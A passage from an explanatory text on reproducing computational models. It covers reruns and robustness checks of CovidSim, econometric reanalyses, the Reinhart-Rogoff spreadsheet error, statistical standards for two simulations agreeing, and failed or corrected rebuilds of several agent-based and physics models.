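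Rerunning the program unchanged would have reproduced these totals without explaining them. Having the program also let Rice and his colleagues explain the totals by splitting the deaths by age and following them over time. They also tested a rival explanation, that children kept out of school infect older relatives at home, but doubling the contacts within households made little difference. The finding is about the model, however, and Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at Edinburgh, told the Science Media Centre that the scenario was probably unrealistic because real governments reimpose restrictions when a second wave arrives.

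Report 9 describes the closures as covering schools and universities, but the released input file for this scenario leaves universities open. Rerunning the file reproduces the published totals, so the match would not have revealed the discrepancy. Rice and his colleagues noticed it and mentioned it in a parenthesis, yet their discussion still says that they confirmed the effect of "school and university closures."

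Their summary says that they "independently validated and verified" the model, which is too strong, because they used Imperial's code and inputs, received advice from Ferguson, and had helped test the code before its release. Keeling found it unclear whether they had only rerun the program or had also examined its assumptions. They did compare its results with real deaths. The results matched well once they raised the reproduction number, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune, to between 3.0 and 3.5. The runs they were reproducing had used 2.2 and 2.4. They also had to start the epidemic earlier than Report 9 had assumed. They acknowledge that changing other parameters might also have fitted the deaths.

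Imperial's response team told the Science Media Centre that the study confirmed its modeling as "robust, reproducible and sound in its conclusions." The reruns support the claim that the modeling was reproducible, but testing whether the forecasts were robust required changing the inputs.

### What happened when the inputs changed

CWI's *Researchers find substantial uncertainties in Covid-19 pandemic simulations* (2021) describes how Edeling's team did this on a large scale. The team considered 60 of CovidSim's 940 parameters important and narrowed these down to the 19 that most affected the results. It used data or expert opinion to choose a plausible range for each of the 19, and treated every value in the range as equally likely. It then ran the program 3,000 times for each of two sets of restrictions, with a different combination of values each time.

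To measure how far the program magnified uncertainty, the researchers divided the relative spread of the outputs by the relative spread of the inputs:

amplification = average of (σ ÷ μ) over the outputs ÷ average of (σ ÷ μ) over the inputs

The relative spread of a quantity is σ/μ, where μ is its mean and σ is its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values scatter around the mean. The inputs had an average relative spread of 0.195. The projected deaths had a relative spread of 0.61 under the stricter restrictions, so the program roughly tripled the uncertainty. Under the looser restrictions it was 0.39, about double that of the inputs.

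For the stricter scenario, Report 9 projected 8,700 deaths over 800 days. The reworked code gives 9,500, which is 9% more, so this result must be among the exceptions to Eglen's "mostly under 5%." Edeling's team obtained an average nearly twice as high, with a small chance of five or six times the figure in Report 9. The difference between the two versions of the code, which the critics had focused on, was therefore much smaller than the uncertainty from not knowing the right inputs. Three parameters caused half of the variation: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the delay before infected people isolated themselves, and how well social distancing worked. CWI notes that two of these depend on human behavior and policy, which are difficult to model.

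The wider ranges still failed to cover the UK's actual deaths well, and in the stricter scenario the projections were clearly too low. This is weaker evidence against Report 9 than it may appear, because its authors had not claimed that their parameters would match deaths in the coming months, and neither scenario describes exactly what the government did. The amplification figures also depend on the ranges the team chose. But a minister who saw only the figure 8,700 could not have known how much it could change, and a perfect rerun would not have helped, because it would have produced the same figure.

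### Reruns and robustness in 110 articles

CovidSim was an unusual case that critics singled out because it was famous. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2026) provides something closer to a general rate. For this study, teams of researchers checked 110 articles, 79 in economics and 31 in political science, from 12 leading journals that require authors to share data and code. Each team first tried to reproduce the published results from the authors' files, then repeated the analysis with other choices it considered reasonable, such as leaving out extreme cases or measuring the outcome differently.

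The teams reproduced more than 85% of the published claims using the authors' own files. In the rest, some code or data was missing, or the code failed to run or gave inconsistent results. If the teams only had to correct a file path or install missing software, they did not count that as a failure. In the second stage, 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant and pointed in the same direction. By the usual standard, an estimate is significant if data like these would turn up less than one time in 20 when there was no real effect.

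The gap exists mainly because a rerun keeps all the authors' choices, while a robustness check changes some of them. When teams redefined the supposed cause, 78% of significant estimates survived, compared with 64% when they changed the sample and 45% when they redefined the outcome.

The cutoff for significance accounts for some of the rest. An estimate that only just passes may fall short after a small change to the sample, even though the effect is almost as large as before. In the median reanalysis, the effect was 99% of its published size. The published results bunched just above the cutoff, while the reanalyses did not. Brodeur and colleagues take this as strong evidence that journals and authors favor results that pass. Rerunning the code cannot detect such selection, because it reproduces a result picked from many attempts as reliably as any other.

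Both percentages are probably higher than in the two fields as a whole. All 12 journals enforce data sharing, and Brodeur and colleagues say their sample may give an "optimistic upper bound" on reproducibility. More experienced teams found fewer robust results, which suggests that less experienced ones missed some problems. Only about 30% of the articles came with both the raw data and the code used to clean it. For most of the others, the teams had to start from data the authors had already prepared, and could not see the earlier steps.

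These articles analyze observed data, not simulations, so their rates don't carry over to computational models. A regression on survey answers may involve a dozen debatable choices, whereas CovidSim has hundreds of parameters. The available figures for simulation are also lower. Heather and colleagues fully reproduced only four of eight healthcare models. Reruns of models probably still succeed more often than robustness checks, because a rerun keeps every choice that a robustness check might change.

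### Reading the files as well as running them

Reading the authors' files can reveal mistakes that rerunning them would only repeat. The best-known example is a spreadsheet that, like Brodeur's articles, analyzes data. *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, reported that advanced economies whose public debt exceeded 90% of gross domestic product (GDP) had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year since the Second World War. Politicians cited the paper to support cutting public spending.

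Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to rebuild Reinhart and Rogoff's result from public data and could not. He could not tell whether the mistake was his or theirs. Reinhart and Rogoff then sent him their working spreadsheet, and he went through its formulas. Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin reported what he found in *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?* (2013). They calculated that average growth above the 90% line was 2.2% a year.

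Part of the difference came from a formula that should have averaged 20 countries but stopped five rows early, leaving out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. This mistake alone lowered the figure by only about 0.3 percentage points. The spreadsheet also lacked some early postwar years of high debt for Australia, Canada and New Zealand.

The remaining difference came from the method of averaging. Reinhart and Rogoff took each country's average growth in its high-debt years and then averaged the countries, so that every country counted equally however many such years it had:

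average = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₇) ÷ 7

where each g is one country's average and seven high-debt countries remained after the slip. Britain had 19 high-debt years with average growth of 2.4%. New Zealand, with its earlier years missing, had only 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. That single year counted for as much as Britain's 19 and pulled the overall average down by about 1.1 percentage points. With the missing years restored, New Zealand's own average becomes 2.6%, and this change alone would raise the overall figure from −0.1% to about 1.4%. Herndon and his coauthors instead gave every year of high debt in any country the same weight.

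Anyone who recalculated the spreadsheet would have got −0.1% every time. The formula that leaves out rows is clearly a mistake, and a reader can find it by checking which rows it covers. The weighting is a choice, which Reinhart and Rogoff defended by arguing that one country's long spell of debt should not dominate the average. To learn how much a result depends on such a choice, someone has to try the alternative, as in a robustness check.

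Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the formula error but denied that they had left out years selectively. They also pointed out that growth was still lower at high debt in the corrected figures, which give 3.2% a year for countries with debt between 60% and 90% of GDP. That association doesn't show whether high debt slows growth or slow growth raises debt, and the corrected figures no longer show the sudden collapse at 90% that had made the paper famous.

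## When do two versions of a model count as agreeing?

Eglen's summary files were identical to Ferguson's because both ran the same code with the same seeds. Someone who re-implements a random simulation cannot expect identical results, even if both programs are correct. Someone therefore has to decide how far apart the two programs' average waits for the hospital can be and still count as agreeing. If the standard is lenient enough, a failed replication can be counted as a success.

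### Why correct programs give different numbers

A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers only for a particular generator. Two programming languages may use different generators, so the same seed can produce different sequences. Even with the same generator, one program may use its first draw to decide when a patient arrives and the other to decide how long a nurse takes. The two simulated days will then differ, even though both programs follow the same rules.

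Rounding can have the same effect. Floating-point arithmetic represents most decimal fractions approximately, so the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the last digit. In the usual format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If two programs add these numbers in different orders, a simulated trader that buys only when the total exceeds 0.6 will buy in one and not in the other, and everything that follows may differ.

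A specification may also leave open the order in which events happen. Suppose one patient leaves a full ward in the same simulated minute that another arrives. One programmer may free the bed first, while another may turn the new patient away first. Changing the random seed doesn't change the long-run average, but changing the order of events can. Both programs can therefore follow the specification and still disagree, however many runs anyone makes.

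### Three levels of agreement

Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996) distinguished three levels at which two models can agree in *Aligning Simulation Models*. The strictest is numerical identity, where both models produce exactly the same numbers. If the programmers worked separately, two programs that agree this closely almost certainly do the same calculation. For the reasons above, re-implementations of models that use random numbers hardly ever reach this level.

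The next level is distributional equivalence, where statistical tests cannot distinguish the two sets of results. This covers the spread of the results as well as their average. Two hospital programs might both give an average wait of 41 minutes, but one might produce hour-long waits far more often. If the distributions agree under a strong test, a reader can rely on the published figure and its range as a correct account of what the model implies.

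Relational equivalence requires only that both models show the same relationships among their results, for example that waits rise as the number of patients rises. A reader can then conclude that closing a department lengthens waits in the model, but not by how many minutes.

Axtell and colleagues developed these levels while trying to reproduce Robert Axelrod's model of how culture spreads. In the model, villages on a square grid copy customs from their neighbors, and are more likely to copy neighbors who are already similar to them. The process stops when every pair of neighbors shares either all customs or none, and Axelrod counted the separate cultural regions that remained. His most surprising finding was that the number of regions rises and then falls as the grid grows.

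The team modified Sugarscape, a larger simulation by two team members, to follow Axelrod's rule, and compared the two models in 12 settings. Tests found no significant difference in 11 of them. In the other, a grid of 20 by 20 villages, Axelrod's program ended with an average of 16.25 regions and Sugarscape with 9.23. The distributions differed, but the relationship between grid size and the number of regions was in the same direction, since both models ended with fewer regions on this grid than on a grid of 10 by 10.

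The cause was a difference the team had noticed but thought too small to remove. Sugarscape went through a shuffled list, so each village acted once per round. Axelrod's program picked a village at random each time, so some acted twice before others had acted once. When the team adopted Axelrod's method, the average rose to 14.8 and the test no longer showed a significant difference.

### How a wrong replication can pass

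Finding no significant difference is weak evidence of agreement if the comparison uses few runs. Suppose that one program gives an average wait of 50 minutes and a faulty re-implementation gives 53, and that single runs of either program scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 10. The usual test divides the gap by its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance:

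z = (53 − 50) ÷ √(10²/n + 10²/n)

where n is the number of runs per version. By convention, a difference is significant if z is above about 2. With 20 runs per version, z is about 0.9 and the faulty program passes. With 2,000 runs, z is about 9.5 and it clearly fails, although the fault is the same.

A test's statistical power is the chance that it detects a real difference. If the true averages are 3 minutes apart, a test with 20 runs per version will detect the difference only about 15% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% requires about 175 runs per version.

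Axtell and colleagues recognized that treating a non-significant difference as agreement rewards replicators for making few runs, but their own comparison had this problem. In one setting, Axelrod's program left an average of 3.2 regions and Sugarscape 5.3, with ten runs each, and the difference was not significant. They concluded that the results very likely came from the same distribution. Ten runs each were too few to support that conclusion. Sugarscape was still using a different method from Axelrod's to choose villages, and a comparison with 40 runs on the larger grid detected the difference.

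Fachada, Lopes and colleagues (2015), in *Model-independent comparison of simulation output*, tested how well such comparisons detect a planted error. They compared two programs for the same predator-prey model on 36 measures, such as the largest number of prey. With 30 runs per version, the correct programs differed significantly on five measures, somewhat more than the two or so expected by chance. When the team introduced an error by removing the step that shuffles the animals before they act, the number rose to 18. With ten runs per version, the error showed up only in the long-run averages of two outputs, the number of predators and the energy of the prey, so a replicator who compared other outputs would have missed it.

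Too many runs cause the opposite problem, because the test then detects differences too small to matter. Axtell and colleagues suggested in a note that replicators instead ask whether two versions differ by no more than a chosen percentage. In the example above, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −3 to 9 minutes with 20 runs per version, and from 2.4 to 3.6 minutes with 2,000. If the hospital can tolerate a gap of 5 minutes, the 20 runs don't show that the versions agree, because the gap could be as large as 9 minutes. The 2,000 runs do show that they agree well enough, although the versions are not the same.

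### Choosing the standard beforehand

Replicators who choose the tolerance after seeing the results can always choose one that their program meets. Wilensky and Rand (2007), in *Making Models Match*, therefore advise them to specify a "replication standard" in advance. It should include the level of agreement they want, the outputs they will compare, and whether they will compare them only at the end of a run or also during it.

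Their advice came from rebuilding a model by Axelrod and Ross Hammond, in which agents of four colors decide whether to help their neighbors. In the original, about three quarters of the agents ended up with an ethnocentric strategy, helping only agents of their own color. Wilensky, Rand and Hammond agreed to compare three percentages and to aim for statistical equivalence. They had ten runs of each version, which they acknowledged was few.

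The first comparison failed on two of the three measures, partly because the student who made it had misread some variable names and counted agents where she meant to count interactions. After Rand corrected this, all three measures differed. He and Wilensky then found that their agents reproduced before interacting, whereas the original agents interacted first. Their program also went through the agents in the same order every time, which favored some of them in the competition for space, while the original shuffled the order.

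| Measure | Original | First comparison | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions consistent with ethnocentrism | 88.5% | 88.1% | 88.7% |
| Cooperative actions | 74.2% | 79.7% | 76.8% |
| Agents with the ethnocentric strategy | 76.3% | 69.1% | 74.7% |

Cooperation still differed significantly in the final version. Wilensky and Rand set this aside because the original paper's main claim concerned ethnocentrism. That is reasonable, but cooperation was one of the three measures they had named, so by the standard they had agreed on, the replication succeeded on two measures and failed on one. Readers can see this only because Wilensky and Rand published all three results.

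They also ask replicators to report how much contact they had with the original authors, whether they read or ran the original code, and which parameter values they tried. They recommend first trying to replicate the model from the paper alone, since someone who studies the code too early may unconsciously copy its author's habits.

### Rebuilding a model of the stock market

Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues set out to rebuild an influential model so that they could extend it (*Testing replication for an agent-based model of market fragmentation and latency arbitrage*, 2026). Elaine Wah and Michael Wellman had published the model in 2016 to study fragmentation, in which people trade the same share on several exchanges.

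Traders in the model see prices on their own exchange at once but see the best prices from the whole market only after a delay. An arbitrageur sees prices on every exchange immediately. If someone on one exchange offers to pay more than a seller on the other is asking, the arbitrageur buys from the seller, sells to the buyer and keeps the difference. Wah and Wellman simulated a single exchange, then two, then added the delay and the arbitrageur. They used three environments, with 24, 58 and 238 traders, and ran 32 settings in all. Their main measure was surplus, the total gain from trading. They found that the arbitrageur generally reduced surplus and that splitting the market across two exchanges had mixed effects.

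Their paper omitted details a programmer needs, such as the share's starting value, how to round prices to whole numbers, and how to measure the gap between buying and selling prices when one side is empty. It also gave numbers only for average surplus and showed everything else in graphs. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues could therefore compare the averages but not the full distributions. Agreement on averages is a stricter standard than relational equivalence but a weaker one than distributional equivalence.

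They first tried an ordinary test on their own program, comparing batches of runs that differed only in their seeds. The test should have rejected agreement about 5% of the time, but it did so between 17% and 49% of the time, depending on the setting, so it would often have failed a perfect replication. It treated one batch's average as exact, although that average also varies by chance.

Ratliff-Crain and colleagues replaced it with a method called the bootstrap. Wah and Wellman had drawn 500 mixtures of trading strategies for each setting and simulated each mixture 100 times. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues ran 5,000 mixtures, also 100 times each, then picked 500 at random, allowing repeats, and averaged their results. They repeated the picking and averaging 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the averages gave the range to expect from a study of the original size. If the published average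 fell outside this range, they rejected agreement. When they tested the method on their own program, it wrongly rejected agreement only 5% to 8% of the time.

Their program matched the published trader surplus in only three of the 32 settings, the three with a single exchange. Someone who checked only those would have concluded that the replication succeeded. Fachada and colleagues recommend comparing at least two sets of parameter values that produce clearly different behavior, to test different parts of the model. In this replication, the mismatch grew as the model became more complicated. In one setting with two exchanges, a delay and an arbitrageur, the traders' surplus was 87% higher than in the paper and the arbitrageur's was 86% lower.

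The team then tried MarketSim, a program that Wellman's research group had released in 2016. To check that they were using it correctly, they tried to reproduce a 2017 study that cites it. The program matched six of the eight published averages they tested, or seven with a wider 99% range. For the 2016 paper, it matched none of the 32 averages. Even with a single exchange, its averages were 11% to 18% higher than the published ones. The released code apparently differs from the program that produced the paper's results, so rerunning it could not confirm them.

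### Two sentences that change the conclusion

MarketSim was still useful because it contained another interpretation of what Ratliff-Crain and colleagues call the "greedy strategy." A trader normally bids below what the share is worth to him, hoping for a certain gain. Under the greedy strategy, he accepts a price already on offer if it gives him a large enough fraction of that gain. Wah and Wellman described this in two sentences and did not specify which exchange's prices he looks at or what he then bids.

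Ratliff-Crain and colleagues assumed that a buyer considers both his own exchange and the delayed prices from the whole market, and bids the price on offer. In MarketSim, the buyer considers only his own exchange and bids the full amount the share is worth to him. With one exchange, this makes no difference because he pays the seller's price either way.

The difference between the two readings can matter a great deal when there are two exchanges and prices are delayed. Suppose a share is worth 100,500 to a buyer. A seller on his own exchange asks 100,200, and the delayed prices still show an offer of 100,100 on the other exchange, though someone has already taken it. Both programs send his bid to the other exchange, where it waits for a new seller. Under the team's reading he has bid 100,100 and will gain 400 if a seller accepts, whereas under MarketSim's he has bid 100,500 and will gain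 nothing.

The team put MarketSim's greedy strategy into their own program and left the rest unchanged. They also found an apparent bug in MarketSim, which treats every order as a purchase when deciding where to send it. But copying the bug generally made the match worse.

| Compared with the 2016 paper | Team's own reading | MarketSim | Own program with MarketSim's greedy strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
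| Average trader surplus | Matches in 3 of 32 settings | 0 of 32 | 5 of 32 |
| Average arbitrageur surplus | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Pattern of total surplus | Different | Same in two of three environments | Same in all three, with one slight exception |
| Pattern of waiting times before a trade | Different | Different | Same in one environment, partly the same in two |
| Number of trades | Lower when there is a delay | Close | Close |

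The combined program came closest, but it failed the numerical test in every setting with a delay. Its agreement with the paper is mostly relational. Readers can conclude that the paper's pattern of gains and losses follows from rules much like these, but they can't rely on the sizes of the effects.

The conclusion about fragmentation reverses under the team's own reading. With 24 traders, an arbitrageur and the shortest delay, total surplus with two exchanges was 9% lower than with one in Wah and Wellman's model, but 11% higher in the team's version. The team found a higher total surplus with two exchanges than with one in 27 of 29 settings, and orders that led to trades always did so faster on average with two. As in Wah and Wellman's model, the arbitrageur generally reduced surplus compared with a fragmented market without one.

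Ratliff-Crain and colleagues argue that their reading fits the text better, since their traders use all the prices they can see. But the better match with MarketSim's strategy suggests that Wah and Wellman's program did something closer to MarketSim's version. The reversal also has a limit, because the team reused Wah and Wellman's mixtures of strategies instead of working out new ones. Wah and Wellman had chosen those mixtures so that no trader would gain by switching. Under a different greedy strategy, traders might prefer other mixtures, and the benefit of fragmentation could then be larger or smaller.

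## What mistakes has rebuilding a model from its description exposed?

Ratliff-Crain and colleagues never found out exactly which rules had produced the published market results. An earlier dispute, over a model of trust, made more progress because the original authors released their code and one of their critics read it.

### A model of trust between strangers

In May 2002 the sociologists Michael Macy and Yoshimichi Sato published an agent-based model in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* to explain Toshio Yamagishi's finding that Americans are more likely than Japanese people to trust strangers, although one might expect more trust in a collectivist culture like Japan's. They proposed that the difference arises because Americans move more often between places and social circles.

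The model's 1,000 agents live in neighborhoods of 10 to 100. In each of 2,000 rounds, an agent picks a partner from its own neighborhood or from a market open to everyone. It then decides whether to trust that partner, and whether to cooperate or cheat. Some agents trust only neighbors they know. Others rely on a signal of the partner's character. This signal is accurate if the partner is firmly honest or firmly dishonest, but no better than chance if the partner wavers.

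Two cooperators each earn 0.7 minus an opportunity cost, which shrinks as the pool of possible partners grows. An agent who cheats a cooperator earns 1 minus that cost, and the victim loses 0.5. If both cheat, or if either refuses to deal, each loses 0.2.

Agents learn from these payoffs. After an action earns a payoff π, the agent changes its probability P of repeating the action to P′:

P′ = P + (1 − P) · λ · π if π is zero or more

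P′ = P + P · λ · π if π is negative

where λ is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent that cheats 99% of the time meets another cheat and loses 0.2. With λ at 1, which Macy and Sato assumed, its chance of cheating next time falls to 0.99 − 0.99 × 0.2, or about 79%. With λ at 0.5 it falls only to about 89%. Agents can also copy more successful neighbors.

Macy and Sato then varied mobility, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how often agents move to another neighborhood. At low mobility, agents dealt only with neighbors. At moderate mobility, they learned to read signals and to trade with strangers. At very high mobility, trust collapsed. Macy and Sato wrote that this rise and fall in trust should "raise a warning flag for the U.S."

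### A rebuild that matched halfway

In *A Replication That Failed*, Will and Hegselmann (2008) tried to rebuild Macy and Sato's model from the article and had to guess at several points. Macy and Sato had written that agents "give the appropriate signal," which could mean an honest signal or the most profitable one. Will and Hegselmann chose honest signals because the article mentioned faked ones as a topic for future research. They also could not tell whether a newcomer that judges others by relationship trusts its new neighbors. They assumed it does not, partly because this brought their results a little closer to the published ones.

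Choosing guesses this way makes a match easier to get, so a mismatch is more informative. Their program reproduced the rise in trust at moderate mobility. But trust in strangers did not collapse even when mobility reached 1, so they could not reproduce the result the warning was based on.

Macy and Sato (2008), in *Reply to Will and Hegselmann*, conceded some omissions. For example, they should have written "newcomers" where they wrote "strangers," and they had not explained how they rounded the number of neighborhoods. Will and Hegselmann had worked without the code, which they said they had requested in several emails. Macy and Sato found two emails with questions about the model and no request for code, though Macy regretted not having offered it.

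Macy and Sato argued that the result without the collapse supported their explanation better than their original result had, because mobility now had only the positive effect that would explain the difference between Japan and the US. Will and Hegselmann answered in *Remark on a Reply* that the central claim in 2002 had been the rise and the fall together, and that the reply did not explain why the fall could not be replicated. Both sides had a point, since the rise alone was enough for the comparison between the two countries, but the warning to Americans depended on the fall. Nobody could yet say whether the cause was a wrong guess by the critics, an omission from the article or a mistake in the original program.

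### What the code contained

Will (2009), in *Resolving a Replication That Failed*, examined the source code that Macy and Sato had provided and found a rule that their article had never mentioned. Newcomers did not update their willingness to enter the market until they had stayed in their new neighborhood for at least one complete round. Will thought this was most probably unintended. If Macy and Sato had meant to program what they described, it was a programming error.

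To test how much the delay mattered, he first wrote a new program that included it and all the other relevant assumptions he had extracted from the code, and ran it with the original parameters and random seeds. Its results were close to the published ones, so he had probably not missed anything else that mattered. Then he removed the delay. He had not expected such a small change to do much, but mobility no longer had any effect on trust in strangers.

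The delay may also explain the collapse in 2002. Agents start out with almost no willingness to enter the market, and if they all move in every round, none stays long enough to learn from it.

A rerun would have repeated the delay and so reproduced the collapse. The mismatch appeared because Will and Hegselmann had worked from the article.

However, the correction did not support the result of their first rebuild, in which mobility had increased trust. In the corrected version, mobility had no effect on trust. Will attributed the difference mainly to two other details of how agents learn. One was that the 2008 program had allowed newcomers to serve as role models for their neighbors.

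### The authors' answer

Will published his programs as *Replicating the Macy & Sato Model* (2009). Macy and Sato experimented with the corrected version and wrote in 2010 that they would now use it instead of their own. They called the delay an unnecessary assumption and did not say whether they had intended it. But they pointed out that Will had left the learning rate at 1.0. When they lowered it to 0.5, trust in strangers nearly doubled as mobility rose from 0 to 0.2, and fell again above that. In their original results, trust had begun to fall only at 0.9, but mobility is below 0.3 in every member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

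Their explanation is that fast learners settle into trusting and trustworthy habits before they learn to judge strangers. They then do badly in the market and go back to dealing with neighbors. Slower learners have time to learn how to judge strangers.

Will had shown that the published results depended on a rule that readers could not have known about. Macy and Sato then showed that a rise and fall can occur without it. Their evidence that it *would* occur is weaker, because they chose the new learning rate after the old one had stopped working and reported results for only one new value. They had also said in 2008 that a rise without a fall supported their theory better than the original results did, and in 2010 they said the same of a rise followed by an early fall. Because they counted both outcomes as support, neither was a severe test of the theory.

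| Date | Effect of mobility on trust in strangers, in the newest results | What a non-specialist who accepted them would have believed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2002 | Trust rises, then collapses at very high mobility | Mobility builds trust, but too much could destroy it |
| June 2008 | Trust rises and does not collapse | Mobility builds trust, and the warning was unfounded |
| October 2009 | No effect after removal of the delay | The model supports neither claim |
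| 2010 | Trust nearly doubles, then falls above 0.2 | Both claims hold, and the danger begins at a level some countries may have reached |

The non-specialist would have had to change her mind three times without learning any new facts about Americans or Japanese people. In their 2008 reply, Macy and Sato described their experiments as "existence proofs" of how mobility could explain the difference in trust under particular conditions. Reading the 2002 article that way would have been less misleading, but its abstract and its warning suggested a stronger claim.

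### A rule for breaking ties

The delay in Macy and Sato's program changed their main result. In a model by Rick Riolo, Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod, a detail missing from the description barely affected the main result, but the people who rebuilt the model later found a problem with its interpretation.

Riolo and his colleagues had argued in *Nature* in 2001 that people can come to help each other without expecting anything back, as long as they help those who resemble them. Each of the 100 agents in their model has a tolerance and a tag, which is a number between 0 and 1. When an agent meets another, it donates if the difference between their tags is no greater than its tolerance. Each donation lowers the donor's score by 0.1 and raises the recipient's by 1. At the end of each generation, the program compares each agent with another chosen at random and copies the one with the higher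 score into the next generation.

In *Replication, Replication and Replication*, Edmonds and Hales (2003) rebuilt the model and got almost exactly the published donation rates when each agent had three or more chances to donate per generation. With two chances, they got 42.6% where Riolo and his colleagues had reported 4.3%. They then wrote a second program, which also gave 42.6%, so a mistake in their first program was unlikely to explain the difference.

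The cause was an omission in the article, which did not specify what happens when two agents have the same score. Ties are common when few agents donate, since most scores are then zero. Edmonds and Hales had broken ties at random. When they always kept the current agent instead of its rival, their results closely followed the published ones.

| Chances to donate per generation | Published donation rate | Rebuilt, ties settled at random | Rebuilt, ties go to the current agent |
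|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 5.1% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 4.3% | 42.6% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 73.6% | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| 10 | 79.2% | 79.4% | 79.4% |

Edmonds and Hales also changed "no greater than" to "less than" in the rule for donating, and donations fell to zero in every setting. Two agents with identical tags differ by 0, so the original rule makes them help each other even if their tolerance is 0, while the stricter rule lets an agent with zero tolerance refuse. The high donation rates therefore depended on agents being unable to refuse their exact copies. Edmonds and Hales checked this by adding slight random noise to the tags when agents reproduced, so that copies were no longer identical. With three chances to donate, the rate fell from about 74% to between 1.5% and 5.1%, depending on the rule for ties.

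The original program correctly followed its published donation rule. Riolo and his colleagues described agents donating to others with "sufficiently similar" tags, but nearly all the donations in the rebuilt model went to agents with identical tags. A replicator who tested only the case of three chances would have matched the main result to within 0.1 percentage points and might have kept believing the wrong explanation for it.

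The case Edmonds and Hales describe shows that a paper can report the right numbers and still be wrong about what caused them. They conclude that unreplicated simulation models "can not be trusted," but one case cannot establish that for models in general.

### A norm that lasted a hundred generations

Galán and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt another of Axelrod's models, from 1986, in which 20 agents repeatedly get the chance to cheat. An agent that cheats gains 3, and each of the others loses 1. Any agent that sees it can punish the cheat, who then loses 9, but the punisher loses 2. Agents differ in how boldly they cheat and how readily they punish, and the most successful ones leave the most offspring.

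Punishing cheaters lowers an agent's own score, so agents stop doing it and cheating spreads. Axelrod added what he called a metanorm, under which agents can also punish those who saw someone cheat and did nothing. A norm against cheating took hold in all five of his runs, each lasting 100 generations, and he concluded that metanorms can prevent cheating if the initial conditions are favorable enough.

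Galán and Izquierdo ran their program 1,000 times for a million generations each. After 100 generations the norm had almost always taken hold, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed. When hardly anyone cheats, agents who fail to punish rarely get caught, so agents can gradually become less willing to punish, until cheating becomes advantageous again. Galán and Izquierdo also showed mathematically that the initial conditions make no difference in the long run, because mutations can take the population from any state to any other.

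Galán and Izquierdo also got the opposite of Axelrod's result by changing the payoffs. In his version, an agent can gain at most 3 by cheating in a round but can lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. When they divided both the penalty for not punishing and the punisher's loss from imposing it by ten, the norm quickly collapsed. Oddly, it held in almost all runs when they raised the payoff for cheating from 3 to 10. More agents then cheated, so those who failed to punish were caught more often and agents stayed ready to punish.

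None of this was a programming error, and anyone with Axelrod's code could have found it by running the program for longer or with other values. Galán and Izquierdo say their work is not a critique of Axelrod because nobody had the necessary computing power in 1986. Axelrod had not explained how he kept the population at 20, so they had to choose a method. They acknowledge in a note that the long-run results can change significantly depending on how generations in which everyone has the same payoff are treated. How often the norm collapses in their results may therefore depend partly on their guess about his method.

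Prietula and Conway (2009), in *The evolution of metanorms*, replicated the same model and found results "generally supportive of the original." Galán and Izquierdo could have reported the same if they had stopped after 100 generations. Readers of a replication therefore need to know whether the replicators tried anything beyond the original settings. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) went beyond them for Axelrod's best-known work, a contest between strategies for a repeated game of cooperation. It found that the original entries had been especially favorable to the winner, Tit for Tat.

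### Two programs for the same water

When two programs disagree, it can take years to find out which is wrong. Physics Today's *The war over supercooled water* (2018) describes a dispute between two teams of theorists who had each programmed the same published model of water, ST2. Pablo Debenedetti's team at Princeton simulated water far below its freezing point and in 2009 reported that it could exist as two liquids, one denser than the other. David Chandler and David Limmer, at the University of California, Berkeley, found only one liquid. Their paper *The Putative Liquid-Liquid Transition is a Liquid-Solid Transition* (2011) argued that the supposed transition between two liquids was really from liquid to solid.

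The chemist Austen Angell told Physics Today that people tended to believe Chandler because of his track record. Goldman considered track records perhaps the best sign of expertise available to outsiders, but in this case Chandler's misled people. A third group, Sciortino, Saika-Voivod and Poole (2011), gave better guidance in *Study of the ST2 model of water*, which supported the Princeton result and found no sign of crystals forming during their runs.

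The dispute continued because Chandler and Limmer said that the second liquid was ice that had not finished freezing, and that the Princeton team had not run its simulations long enough to see this. The Princeton team made its program three or four times faster, ran it for longer and still found no ice. It also repeated the calculation with half a dozen different methods. These checks made the Princeton result more credible, but they could not show what had gone wrong at Berkeley.

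The Princeton team asked for the Berkeley code in late 2013 and published its own code about a year later, hoping that Chandler and Limmer would do the same. Limmer says he was willing to share the code but lacked the time and staff to prepare it for outsiders. In 2016 Chandler wrote in *Nature* that the scripts were "freely available upon request." The Princeton team requested them, appealed to the journal's editors, and eventually received a working version. The team found the error within months.

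The Berkeley program tried out new arrangements of the molecules by letting them move for a short time. It used a shortcut to set their initial speeds, picking pairs of molecules and swapping the velocities of their atoms. This made the simulated water behave as if it were tens of degrees hotter than intended, too hot for two separate liquids to exist. When the Princeton team replaced the shortcut with a standard method, the disagreement disappeared. Palmer, Haji-Akbari and colleagues (2018) published the finding as a *Comment* on the Berkeley papers. Jeremy Palmer, the lead author, told Physics Today that nobody could have reproduced the shortcut from the published description.

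Limmer maintains that the method was unconventional but not necessarily wrong. His written response did not pass peer review, and other groups have since confirmed the Princeton calculations. Those calculations are about ST2, a water model that gets many properties of real water wrong. According to the American Physical Society, later simulations support a transition between two liquids even more strongly, but the transition remains difficult to detect in experiments.

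### How often a rebuild succeeds

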